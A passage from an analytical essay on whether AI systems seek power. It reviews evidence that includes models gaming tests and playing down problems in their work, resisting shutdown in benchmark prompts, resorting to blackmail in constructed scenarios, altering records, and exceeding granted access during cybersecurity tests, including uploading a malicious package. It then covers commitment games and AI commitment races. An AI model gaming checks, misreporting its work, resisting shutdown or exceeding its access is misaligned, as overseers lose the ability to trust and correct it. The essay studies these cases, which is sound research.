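These results make it less likely that the goals of AI systems resemble a uniform draw. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current systems that write the expected test answers into their code, train on the test data or play down problems in their work. It argues that their misbehaviour, though still somewhat incoherent, increasingly centres on scoring well. An agent that aims to score well might still want power, since controlling the grader would be a reliable way to do so. But that argument relies on a specific goal, so it doesn't need a theorem about most goals.

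### A test of instrumental reasoning

*InstrumentalEval*, a 2025 benchmark, tests what language models write for signs of instrumental goals. Its 76 tasks cover six categories: evading shutdown, hacking, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. Hacking and self-replication might give a model more resources, but resource acquisition isn't a separate category.

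Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the tasks to 16 successive versions of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Its developers had first trained it to imitate example answers, then to produce answers people prefer. They finished with reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored each response from 0 to 1 for instrumental reasoning, and the researchers counted the responses that scored at least 0.5.

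| Version of the model | Responses counted as instrumental | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After learning preferences | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final version | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

Between the first version and the last, 13 tasks stopped producing instrumental responses and 3 started to. The overall drop in scores was significant in two statistical tests, although the p-values in the paper's abstract and main text differ, ranging from 0.009 to 0.03. A larger model with 32 billion parameters showed a similar fall, from 35.5 to 22.4 percent.

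The rise in the middle is less certain. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 69 percent of responses on average, but on only 55 percent at step 200, little better than the 50 percent expected by chance. The researchers also capped responses at 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text), which could distort the comparison if later versions reason for longer and hit the cap before reaching a decision.

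Alparslan and colleagues also checked whether sinister wording explained the pattern. They classified 41 of the 76 prompts as harmful in tone and also marked those that appealed to the social good or presented humans as obstacles. Together these features explained only about 15 percent of the variation in scores, and adjusting the scores for harmful wording left the final drop unchanged. But even a politely worded prompt can invite a model to resist shutdown by making shutdown the subject of the task. The results therefore show how readily a model expresses resistance in writing when a prompt invites it, but not how often it would do so unprompted or act on it.

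The final drop is evidence against the view that reinforcement learning always makes models more inclined to seek power. It is weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, because these maths and coding tasks probably gave the model little chance to benefit from power. The failed replication by vigji provides similar evidence, but it used the same model family, so both results may be specific to Olmo.

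### Misbehaviour in tests and real systems

Behaviour that looks like a survival drive can have a simpler explanation. Models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude, have resorted to blackmail in constructed scenarios. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic traced Claude's behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself, and says that newer models no longer resort to blackmail.

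If this is right, Claude was at least partly imitating stories about AI rather than working out that survival would serve its goals. The two explanations can overlap, since characters in such stories often reason that way. But they suggest different remedies. Better training text might stop the imitation, whereas an agent that had worked out that survival served its goal might do so again if it kept that goal.

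In later case studies, Anthropic describes models that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person acting on their behalf. The models' aims included protecting another model and influencing an evaluation. Because these aims went against the user's instructions, the behaviour is closer to spontaneous misbehaviour than an answer to a question about shutdown is. But the researchers had built the situations, and the models were trying to change a particular result, not gather general-purpose resources.

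Monitoring figures suggest that such acts are rare outside tests designed to provoke them. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on its 2026 model Mythos Preview, says that monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of its responses. The model gave helper agents more permissions than it should have at a similarly low rate. When testers supplied the beginning of its response in coding tasks, it behaved destructively 18 to 25 percent of the time. The figures cover different acts, so we can't divide one by the other, but they show why a test that pushes a model towards misbehaviour is a poor guide to how often it misbehaves without that push. Even a low rate can mean many incidents, since 0.01 percent of ten million responses is a thousand.

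Some agents have also gained unauthorised access to real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several Anthropic models, including Mythos 5, did so during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In September 2026, Anthropic published its assessment of four such incidents. The models wrongly believed they were in a simulation, partly because their instructions described one, but they also discounted evidence that the systems were real. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour reckless and misaligned, but found no attempt at concealment.

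These incidents are better evidence than answers to a questionnaire, because the models took actions that affected real organisations. But their assigned task was to break into computers, and they used their access to pursue it. An agent that wanted resources for almost any goal would have had reason to keep the access for later, or to look for money and computing power that the task didn't require.

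## Games in which an extra option hurts its holder

Premise 5, that nobody else changes their behaviour in response, has held in most of the calculations so far because the models contained nobody who could respond. When other agents can see an agent's options, even a free option can leave that agent worse off, even if it has stable goals and makes no mistakes.

### A better move that leads to a worse result

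Two players, Row and Column, choose at the same moment. Column can play Left or Right, but Row can only play Top. If Column plays Left, both get 3. If Column plays Right, Row gets 0 and Column gets 2. Column therefore plays Left, and Row gets 3.

Now suppose someone gives Row a second move, Bottom, for nothing. In each cell below, Row's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
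| Bottom | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Bottom gives Row 1 more than Top whatever Column does, so Row will play Bottom. Column can work this out and switches to Right, which gives Column 1 against Bottom, while Left gives 0. Both players then get 1, which is 2 less than each would get if Row did not have the free option.

Column has no reason to believe a promise from Row to stick to Top, because if Column believed it and played Left, Row would do better by breaking it. Row can get back to a payoff of 3 only by giving up Bottom in a way that Column can see, and should be willing to sacrifice up to 2 units of payoff to do so.

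The proof about free options still holds if we fix what Column does, because Row then gains 1 from having Bottom. Having Bottom hurts Row because Column's choice depends on what Column believes about Row's menu. The next table gives Row's payoff in each case.

| | Column thinks Row has only Top | Column thinks Row has both moves |
|---|---|---|
| Row has only Top | 3 | 0 |
| Row has both moves | 4 | 1 |

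Row does best when it has Bottom and Column doesn't know, and worst when Column wrongly suspects that Row has it. If Column thinks Row has Bottom with probability q, Left is worth 3(1 − q) to Column and Right is worth 2(1 − q) + q, so Column plays Right once q is above one half. An agent that could easily have acquired an option in secret may therefore be worse off whether or not it acquired the option, unless it can prove that it didn't.

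Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) describes real situations of this kind. A witness to a crime would be safer if he could bind himself not to testify, because the criminal might otherwise kill him to keep him quiet. A country that is close to having an unstoppable weapon for surprise attacks may have reason to renounce it, if it can, because its enemy might attack before the weapon is ready.

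This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, but few real conflicts are purely zero-sum.

### An incumbent that cannot give way

In other games, one player moves first and the other responds. Suppose a company is deciding whether to enter a market that another company, the incumbent, has to itself. If it enters, the incumbent can fight it with a price war or accommodate it by sharing the market.

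| What happens | Entrant's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 0 | 10 |
| It enters and the incumbent fights | −2 | 2 |
| It enters and the incumbent accommodates | 4 | 5 |

The incumbent would like the entrant to expect a price war. But once the entrant is in the market, the incumbent gets 2 if it fights and 5 if it accommodates. The entrant foresees that the incumbent will accommodate, so it enters, and the incumbent gets 5.

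If the incumbent visibly can't accommodate, perhaps because it has signed contracts that force it to keep its prices low, the entrant expects −2 from entering and stays out. Losing the option to accommodate therefore doubles the incumbent's payoff to 10. This gain comes at the entrant's expense, whereas both players gained when Row gave up Bottom in the game between Row and Column.

*Commitment* means giving up an option in a way that can't be undone and that others can see. The same payoffs show why each part of this definition matters:

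- If the entrant doesn't know that the incumbent can't accommodate, it enters. The incumbent then has to fight and gets 2, which is less than if it had kept the option.
- If the incumbent can cancel the contracts for less than 3, it will do so after the entrant arrives, because accommodating is worth 3 more to it than fighting. An entrant that knows this will enter.
- If the entrant has already entered and can't leave, the contracts only force the incumbent into a price war.

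The threat of a fight can deter the entrant even if it isn't certain the incumbent will fight. If it thinks the incumbent will fight with probability p, its expected payoff from entering is 4 − 6p, so it stays out when p is above two-thirds.

### Schelling on binding oneself

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), which became a chapter of his 1960 book, Schelling argued that giving up an option often helps a bargainer, because "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". When both sides know that a range of deals would suit them, each knows that the other could give way and still accept the result. A side that visibly can't give way therefore has the advantage.

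His main example is a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer would like to pay only $16,000, which the seller would accept if he had no hope of getting more. Saying "I won't go higher" achieves little, since the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer. So the buyer makes a legally binding bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000 the house would now cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him. He shows the seller the bet, and the seller can only take $16,000 or lose the sale. Any forfeit of at least $4,000 would have worked, because it would have made every price above $16,000 unacceptable to the buyer.

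Schelling also pointed out how the plan could fail. The seller could offer the third person a small payment to cancel the bet and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000. The third person would get nothing from that sale. The buyer could prevent this by betting with so many people that the seller couldn't afford to deal with them all. The plan could also fail if the seller had made a binding commitment to $19,000 before the buyer arrived.

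Outside such artificial cases, people bind themselves in less exact ways. Union leaders may persuade their members that a company can afford $2 an hour, so that the members would throw them out for accepting $1.60. The leaders then couldn't accept less even if they wanted to. A government can set its negotiators' limits in law when the legislature won't meet again before the deadline. A side with many other negotiations ahead can stake its reputation on standing firm in this one. None of these methods is as reliable as the bet, and Schelling noted that neither side may know exactly how strong such a commitment is.

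Giving up an option can also protect an agent from threats. A robber has less reason to threaten a bank manager if a time lock prevents the manager from opening the vault. Some trucks carried signs saying that the driver couldn't control the alarm and lock. In both cases, being able to comply would make the person worth threatening. Robbers have to know about these devices, or they may make the threat anyway.

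Schelling concluded that intelligence, money, physical strength and military force are not always advantages in bargaining, and are sometimes disadvantages. A government that can't collect taxes or defend itself may receive help that others would refuse if it could manage alone. Someone too foolish to understand a threat can't be deterred by it. These cases don't show that weakness usually helps. A rich buyer can often wait longer or look for another house, and a strong country can do many things that don't depend on bargaining. But Schelling's conclusion bears directly on the claim that agents will seek resources and power, because a resource that gives an agent more options won't necessarily help it in a negotiation.

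### What if others may misread the commitment?

In the examples so far, other players either see a commitment perfectly or don't see it at all. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight chance of misreading the first move can remove the advantage of moving first.

We can see why by letting Row move first and Column see the move perfectly. Row then plays Top and gets 3, because Column would answer Bottom with Right and leave Row with 1. Playing Top first has the same effect as giving up Bottom.

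Now suppose Column misreads one move in a hundred. Row always playing Top can't be an equilibrium. If Column were sure that Row had played Top, Column would treat an apparent Bottom as a misreading and play Left regardless, so Row could get 4 by playing Bottom. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises has Row playing Bottom and Column always playing Right. Both get 1, as if Column couldn't see Row's move at all.

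Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. If we allow them, our game has another equilibrium:

- Row plays Top 99 percent of the time.
- If Column sees Top, Column plays Left.
- If Column sees Bottom, Column still plays Left about 66 percent of the time.

When Column sees Bottom, it is then equally likely that Row played it or that Column misread the move, so Column does equally well with Left or Right. Row gets about 2.99 from either move and so has no reason to change how often it plays each. The smaller the chance of error, the closer this equilibrium comes to the result with perfect observation. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends the analysis to games with more players. It shows that, except for special combinations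 of payoffs, when errors are small there is an equilibrium close to at least one equilibrium outcome of the game with perfect observation.

So theory allows the commitment to be worth almost everything or nothing. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested which result people reach. Students in Berlin played for money in a game where the first mover's incentives had the same pattern as Row's. The second mover then received a signal about the first move, and the signal had a known probability of being wrong. Pairs changed after every round, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner. The table shows how many first movers made the move that corresponds to Top.

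| Chance of a wrong signal | First movers | Chose "Top" in the first round | Chose "Top" in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| 1% | 20 | 13 | 19 |
| 10%, five rounds | 20 | 7 | 14 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 11 | 3 | 9 |

With a 10 percent chance of error, inexperienced players behaved somewhat as Bagwell's argument suggests, but with experience most learned to commit. In the noisy games, second movers who received the signal for "Top" responded as the first mover hoped in 196 of 212 cases.

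The students probably hadn't worked out the right odds for randomising. In Huck and Müller's simpler explanation, second movers mostly treated the signal as the move itself, and first movers learned they could rely on this. A second mover that reasoned more carefully about the chance of error might be harder to influence, so an agent's commitments could be worth less against a more sophisticated rival.

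The second player may also have to give up some payoff to observe the first move. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, even a small loss of this kind leaves both sides with the payoffs they would get if nobody could observe the move. The intuition is similar to Bagwell's. If Column were certain that Row had played Top, Column wouldn't pay even a cent to check, and Row could then safely play Bottom. An agent that wants to gain from giving up options should therefore make it easy to check that it has done so. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) considers intermediate cases, such as security problems in which an attacker can observe some aspects of a defender's actions but not others.

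### An option that helps without being used

When other agents respond to an agent's options, their response may also help the agent. *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice* (Ben-Porath and Dekel, 1992) gives an example in which a player gains from being able to harm herself.

Suppose Ann and Bob each have to choose between a concert and a film without talking to each other. If they both go to the concert, Ann gets 5 and Bob gets 1. If they both go to the film, Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 5. If they go to different places, both get 0. Going to the concert together and going to the film together are both equilibria, and Ann and Bob can't tell from the payoffs which one to expect.

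Now give Ann the option of destroying 2 units of her own payoff in front of Bob before they choose, which economists call *burning money*. Bob can reason as follows:

1. If Ann burned 2 and then went to the film, she would end up with at most 1 − 2 = −1. She could get at least 0 by going to the film without burning anything. So if she burns 2, she must be going to the concert.
2. Bob would therefore join her at the concert, and she would end up with 5 − 2 = 3. Ann knows this, so she can count on getting 3 by burning.
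3. If she doesn't burn anything and goes to the film, she gets at most 1. So if she doesn't burn anything, she must also be going to the concert.

Bob therefore goes to the concert in either case. Ann gets 5 without burning anything, because she could have burned 2. For an agent acting alone, an option it never uses usually adds nothing, but here the unused option determines which equilibrium the players reach. It hurts Bob, who might otherwise have had the evening at the film that he preferred.

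Ben-Porath and Dekel prove a general version for two-player games with finitely many strategies. A player who can burn money in small enough steps gets her favourite outcome if she strictly prefers it to every other and the other player's part in it is his only best reply. Their example shows why the steps must be small. Two players get 90 each if they coordinate on one outcome, 72 each if they coordinate on another and 0 if they fail to coordinate. A player can guarantee herself an average of 40 by choosing at random with the right odds, so burning money before aiming for the 72 is clearly a mistake only if she burns at least 32. But that would leave her with at most 58 from the better outcome, which is less than the 72 she might get without burning anything, so the third step of the reasoning fails. The reasoning works if she can choose from a range of smaller amounts.

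The result also depends on Bob being unable to burn money. If he can, he can answer Ann's signal with his own. Whoever can burn last has the advantage when they take turns, and when they burn at the same time, even players who both prefer the same outcome may fail to reach it. Usually both sides can incur costs, so Ben-Porath and Dekel conclude that signalling future actions this way is "at the least, problematic".

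The argument also makes the demanding assumption that Bob will draw a conclusion from something Ann didn't do, and that she expects him to. If he infers nothing from her inaction, her option is worth nothing. When an option's value depends on how others reason, an agent can't easily tell in advance what it is worth.

### Free information that does harm

By Good's theorem, free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent acting alone, but it can lower a player's expected utility in a game. Suppose two farmers know that a flood will destroy exactly one of their two crops, with equal chances for each. An intact crop is worth 100 and a flooded one is worth 0. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the money they have, so both dislike risk.

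If they don't share the risk, each has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 = 5. If they agree beforehand to split the surviving crop, each is certain to get 50, which has a utility of about 7.1. So they should both sign.

Now suppose a perfect public forecast arrives before they can sign. The farmer whose crop is safe will refuse to share it, so there is no deal. Before they hear the forecast, each farmer's expected utility is therefore 5 again. The forecast is free and accurate, but it makes both farmers worse off in expectation because it prevents them from insuring each other.

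If only one farmer hears the forecast and his neighbour doesn't know he has, he can sign if his own crop will flood and refuse if it won't, for an expected utility of about 8.5. If his neighbour does know, she will realise that he would sign only if her crop were the safe one, so she will refuse to sign and his expected utility will fall to 5. As with Bottom, an advantage that helps its holder when it is secret can be worse than no advantage when the other player knows about it.

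*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) presents a model in which a community should pay nothing to have an outsider tell everyone at once which future will occur. The model leaves out useful responses to the news, such as building a flood wall or planting a different crop. When people can respond in such ways, a public forecast may do more good than harm.

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objected that the usual examples of harmful information compare equilibria of two different games. He placed both situations inside one larger game and showed that improving only one player's information can't then make that player worse off. The farmer who hears the forecast in secret is an example. Neyman's result preserves the principle that information is useful in itself, but an agent deciding whether to get information that others will know it has must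 still consider how they will respond.

Sometimes that response does no harm. *Positive value of information in games* identifies a general class of games in which every player benefits from more information. Roughly, these are games in which one outcome is best for every player, so no player has a reason to use the information against another.

### A free road that makes every journey longer

An option can also hurt agents when many of them receive it together, even if none of them cares what the others can do. The best-known case is Braess's paradox, which the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968.

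Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from one town to another every morning. They can take a northern or a southern route. Each route has a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes, and a narrow road, which takes one minute for every hundred cars on it. The northern route begins with its narrow road, and the southern route ends with its narrow road. The drivers divide equally between the routes, so each journey takes

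2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

The government then builds a short link from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one. Using it costs nothing and takes no time. A driver can now take both narrow roads and avoid both wide ones. Even if all 4,000 cars use a narrow road, it takes only 40 minutes, less than the 45 minutes on a wide road. Every driver therefore takes both narrow roads, and each journey takes

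4,000/100 + 4,000/100 = 80 minutes.

The old routes are still open, but a driver who went back to one would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. So nobody has a reason to go back, although closing the link would save everyone 15 minutes.

If only one driver could use the link, her journey would take about 40 minutes, because each narrow road would carry only about 2,000 cars. This would save her 25 minutes. The extra option helps any single driver if the others don't change their routes, but they do, because they have the same option and the same reason to use it. If we multiplied one driver's saving by 4,000, we would predict a large total saving, but the link would actually cause a traffic jam.

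We could make the same mistake by showing that each agent would benefit if it alone acquired more of a resource, without working out what happens after all the agents have adjusted. With much lighter traffic, the narrow roads would be quick enough for the link to help everyone, so the paradox doesn't show that shared options usually do harm.

### Races to commit

If an agent can gain by removing an option before its rivals act, its rivals may try to do the same. Schelling imagined a buyer and a seller who bargain by letter, in a society where certain words make an offer absolutely binding. A letter binds its writer when he signs it, but the other person learns of it only when it arrives. If both sign before hearing from each other, and their prices are incompatible, there is no sale, even though many prices would have suited them both. A bargainer who is known to be out of reach has an advantage,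 since no letter can arrive in time to stop him from committing himself.

Suppose two agents can share 10 units if they agree on a division. If neither commits to a demand, they split the units equally. If only one commits to demanding 7, the other accepts 3. If both commit to demanding 7, they get nothing.

| | The other stays flexible | The other commits |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to demanding 7 | 7 | 0 |
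| Stay flexible | 5 | 3 |

Each agent wants to commit if the other doesn't, and to stay flexible if the other does. If they choose without seeing each other's decision, and neither has any reason to expect the other to back down, then in the symmetric equilibrium each commits with 40 percent probability. Both therefore commit 16 percent of the time, and in those cases both get nothing. On average each gets 4.2, compared with the 5 they would get if neither could make commitments. The power to remove one's own options is itself an extra option, and here it hurts both agents.

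One remedy is to make commitments harder for everyone. Schelling observed that negotiators who fear a stalemate may agree to keep their talks secret, so that neither side can stake its public reputation on a demand.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, worries about what happens when powerful AI systems face these incentives. He considers agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. He calls them both "bullies" and "cowards", because they threaten others when they expect it to work and give in to threats they believe. Such an agent can do well by committing itself before the others do. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers race towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but they crash if both do it at once.

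Who is first in this race depends on what each agent has learned about the others when it commits, not necessarily on who acts earlier. An agent that learns of a rival's commitment before making its own will adapt to it, so an agent may prefer to commit while it still knows little. But it then has to choose its commitments before it has thought carefully about them.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and alter themselves so that they will resist and punish anyone who bullies them, but their standards for what counts as bullying differ slightly. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, in which each side gets the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Many years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into a war.

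Two reasonable standards can conflict, as in this invented example. Agent A can get at most 10 from a deal and agent B at most 6. The best available deals run in a straight line from one that gives both of them 6 to one that gives A 10 and B nothing. The Nash solution gives each agent 6, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 71 percent of its maximum, which is 7.1 for A and 4.3 for B. If A has bound itself to fight for 7.1 and B for 6, no deal can satisfy both. Both agents would have done much better under either standard than in a war.

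Kokotajlo argues that even agents capable enough to see the danger and choose more sensible commitments might feel pressure to commit early, because waiting to think gives their rivals a chance to go first. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but he argues that a person can't usually make an unbreakable commitment at will, whereas an AI system might only have to alter its own code. It might also care less about its reputation if it doesn't expect to meet many others of similar power.

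The seriousness of the danger depends on the example's assumptions that agents can bind themselves completely and that they expect others to find out and respond. An agent has less to gain by rushing to commit if a rival might misread the commitment or not look for it. An agent that is unsure whom it will meet also has reason to keep some flexibility, much as Strotz thought people were reluctant to bind themselves because of emergencies. Kokotajlo says he isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but he thinks the stakes justify more work on them.

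No one has found a fully convincing solution to commitment races. The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an agent could resist pressure from a rival by not simulating that rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster if both had already raced to commit.

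## Power in zero-sum conflicts

In the last section, the extra move Bottom hurt Row because Column could respond with a move that left them both worse off. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because whatever hurts Row helps Column by the same amount. Column was therefore already keeping Row's payoff as low as possible before Row got the new option.

### Why an extra option is safe against a single opponent

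Since Column's payoff is always the negative of Row's, we only need to write down Row's, u(r, c), for each pair of strategies r and c. A strategy here can be a random choice with fixed odds. For any strategy that Row picks, the worst result is the minimum of u(r, c) over everything Column can do. What Row can guarantee from a set of strategies R is the best of these worst results:

g(R) = max over r in R of min over c of u(r, c).

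Now add strategies to R to get a larger set, S. The worst result of each old strategy stays the same, because it depends only on what Column can do. The proof for menus therefore applies, with each option's worst result in place of its value:

g(S) ≥ g(R).

The proof so far applies to any game. Bottom raised Row's guaranteed payoff from 0 to 1, even though it reduced Row's actual payoff from 3 to 1. In a two-player zero-sum game, these two payoffs are the same. By John von Neumann's *minimax theorem* of 1928, if each side has finitely many moves and can randomise, the highest payoff Row can guarantee equals the lowest payoff Column can hold Row to. This is the *value* of the game, and Row gets it in equilibrium. An extra option can't lower Row's guarantee, so it can't lower Row's equilibrium payoff either.

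In the game of matching pennies, each player secretly chooses heads or tails. Row wins 1 from Column if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Both do best by choosing at random with equal odds, so the game's value is 0. Suppose Row can also stand the coin on its edge, which wins 1 against heads and draws against tails.

| Row's choice | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
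| Heads | 1 | −1 |
| Tails | −1 | 1 |
| Edge | 1 | 0 |

Edge does at least as well as Heads in both columns, so Row no longer needs Heads. If Row plays Tails with probability p and Edge otherwise, its expected payoff is 1 − 2p when Column shows heads and p when Column shows tails. Row's worst-case expected payoff is highest when these are equal, at p = 1/3, which guarantees Row an expected payoff of 1/3. Column can prevent Row from expecting more than that by showing heads with probability 1/3.

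Row gains 1/3 from the new option, and Column loses the same amount. Row would therefore pay up to 1/3 to get the option, and Column would pay up to 1/3 to block it. So premise 1 holds in this game, but premise 5, that nobody else changes their behaviour in response, is especially hard to defend. If Row and Column pay outsiders to help them acquire or block the option, both can end up poorer, so the wider game is no longer zero-sum.

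Being suspected of having an option also has a different effect here. Row did worst in the earlier game when Column wrongly thought that Row had Bottom. In matching pennies, a false suspicion helps Row, provided that Row knows about it:

| | Column thinks Row has two choices | Column thinks Row has three |
|---|---|---|
| Row has two choices | 0 | 1/3 |
| Row has three choices | 1/2 | 1/3 |

If Column is guarding against an Edge that Row doesn't have, Column plays Tails two-thirds of the time, and Row can exploit this by always playing Tails.

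### The three-way duel

With a third player, an extra option can hurt its holder even when the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. *Triple Duel* (Lee, 1999) gives the rules of a classic example, a duel among three men. Smith always hits his target, Brown hits 80 percent of the time and Jones 50 percent, and all three know this. They draw lots for the order and fire single shots in turn until two of them are dead. Each can aim wherever he likes. Exactly one man survives, so their chances of survival add up to 1.

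Anyone who shoots to kill will aim at the better of his two opponents, because he would rather face the worse one afterwards. Smith and Brown therefore aim at each other. Jones does best by firing into the ground until one of them is dead, since he then gets the first shot at the survivor. If he killed Smith himself, Brown would get the first shot at him.

Jones's chances depend on whether Smith or Brown fires first:

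- If Smith does, he kills Brown. Jones then has one shot at Smith, so his chance of survival is 1/2.
- If Brown does, he kills Smith 80 percent of the time. Jones then starts a duel with Brown, which he wins with probability 0.5/(1 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 5/9. If Brown misses, Smith kills him and Jones again has a chance of 1/2. Overall, Jones survives with probability 0.8 × 5/9 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 49/90.

The two cases are equally likely, so Jones survives 47/90 of the time, or about 52 percent. Smith survives 3/10 of the time and Brown only 8/45. Morris (2009) gets the same figures but has to assume that someone will eventually shoot to hit, since otherwise all three could keep firing into the ground forever.

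We can treat Smith's perfect aim as a set of extra options, since he could imitate a worse shot by missing on purpose some of the time. But if he visibly injures his hand and can now hit his target only 40 percent of the time, Brown and Jones aim at each other while Smith fires into the ground.

| Smith's accuracy | Smith survives | Brown survives | Jones survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 18% | 52% |
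| 40% | 49% | 36% | 14% |

Smith gains 19 percentage points by becoming a much worse shot. He couldn't get the same result by promising to miss, because the others know he would rather hit when his turn comes.

Smith's guarantee is still higher with better aim, as the proof requires. If Brown and Jones both fired at him whenever they could, he would survive about 24 percent of the time with perfect aim and about 6 percent with the injured hand. But Brown and Jones each want to survive, and harming Smith helps them only when he is the main threat. His actual chances can therefore be well above his guarantee, and can fall when the guarantee rises.

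The minimax theorem doesn't generally extend to constant-sum games with three or more players. The computer scientist Constantinos Daskalakis and a colleague proved a version for zero-sum games that break down into separate games between pairs of players. The theorem's limits matter when AI systems learn a game by playing against copies of themselves. MacQueen and Wright explain in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* that the usual guarantee for this method covers the special case of two-player constant-sum games, and that the opponents a system meets after training may behave very differently from its copies.

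In *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, Ferguson considers a three-person duel in which the players choose their own accuracy and chance decides who fires next. They choose one after another, each knowing the earlier choices, and no two may choose the same number. The first player chooses 50 percent, the second 100 percent and the third just under 50 percent, which gives them about a 1/4, 1/3 and 5/12 chance of winning, respectively. Two of the three players therefore prefer to hit only about half the time, even though they could have had almost perfect aim.

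But being weak isn't an advantage in itself. If Jones hit only 10 percent of the time in the original duel, he would survive about 11 percent of the time and Smith about 54 percent. Jones's poor aim helps him because the others leave him until last, but he still has to win the final duel.

### Power to and power over

In a duel to the death, one person can survive only if the other dies. Whether power is zero-sum in general depends partly on what we mean by it. *Power to* is the ability to achieve things, such as curing a disease or growing more food, while *power over* is the ability to affect what other people do. Tarsney's definition and Turner and colleagues' definition both describe power to, so neither implies that one agent's gain is another's loss.

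The political scientist James Read (2012) reviews the long dispute over whether one person's gain in power must be another's loss in *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?* He points out that in one book Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power as the present means to get some future good, which doesn't require anyone else to lose. In another, Hobbes considered people in conflict and concluded that equal powers cancel out, so only the excess of one person's power over another's counts. The second account describes what happens when people compete for scarce goods without law or trust, and it may not hold where they can cooperate safely.

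Some later theorists built conflict into the concept. The political scientist Robert Dahl said that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B wouldn't otherwise do. A good teacher has this kind of power and uses it for the student's benefit. But researchers who wanted to measure power looked for cases where people disagreed and recorded who got their way. Read argues that this method turned a neutral definition into a zero-sum one. If we count only contests with a winner and a loser, we will find that power comes at others' expense.

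The sociologist Talcott Parsons made the most detailed case against the zero-sum view in the 1950s and 1960s. He compared power to bank credit. Depositors trust a bank with their savings, the bank lends the money to businesses, and the new investment can make the whole economy richer. Similarly, citizens who accept new obligations to their government allow it to do things that none of them could do alone. Power can also shrink for everyone if people lose trust in the government, as credit does in a bank run. Parsons treated zero-sum power as a special case in which nobody creates new power, so the total stays constant and one group can gain only at another's expense.

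Parsons's critics replied that he explained how a society's total power grows but not who gets it. Read compares him to an economist who can track a country's GDP but not the income of a typical household. The sociologist Michael Mann used Parsons's theory to describe the first states, which appeared in Mesopotamia, Egypt and elsewhere around 3000 BC. These states could do far more than the communities before them, but Mann thought that most of their subjects had probably lost out because they could no longer leave.

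In international relations, scholars of the "Realist" school, such as Robert Gilpin, hold that one state's gain in power is necessarily another's loss, even if both states are getting richer. This follows if a state's power is its ability to win a war against its rivals. David Baldwin objected that military strength is useful only for some purposes, and that two states can both gain influence over each other at the same time. When two countries start to trade, for example, each gains the ability to threaten to withhold something the other values.

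Domestic politics mixes conflict and cooperation too. Only one side can win an election, but both benefit from rules that let the loser try again next time. Mark Haugaard argued that such rules increase the total power in the system, compared with a struggle in which the loser may never recover. Read adds that this holds only if the loser has a real chance of winning later, which a permanent minority may not have. Read considers the variable-sum view more promising but thinks nobody has fully worked it out yet.

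### When everyone can have full power

Even absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, needn't be zero-sum. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, and are so meek that if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each friend could therefore get any pizza, so by Tarsney's definition each has absolute power over the order.

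The friends couldn't all use this power in different ways at once, since there is only one pizza. The definition counts each friend's power separately, based on what that friend could achieve given how the others are disposed to behave. If one friend becomes stubborn and insists on anchovies, the others lose their power over the order, but the stubborn friend has no more power than before.

Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, because one agent can then get its way only if the others can't stop it. An agent that seeks power in these circumstances will also, to some extent, try to disempower others. Tarsney doesn't work out exactly when this happens, and leaves that to later research.

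### Resources whose value depends on rank

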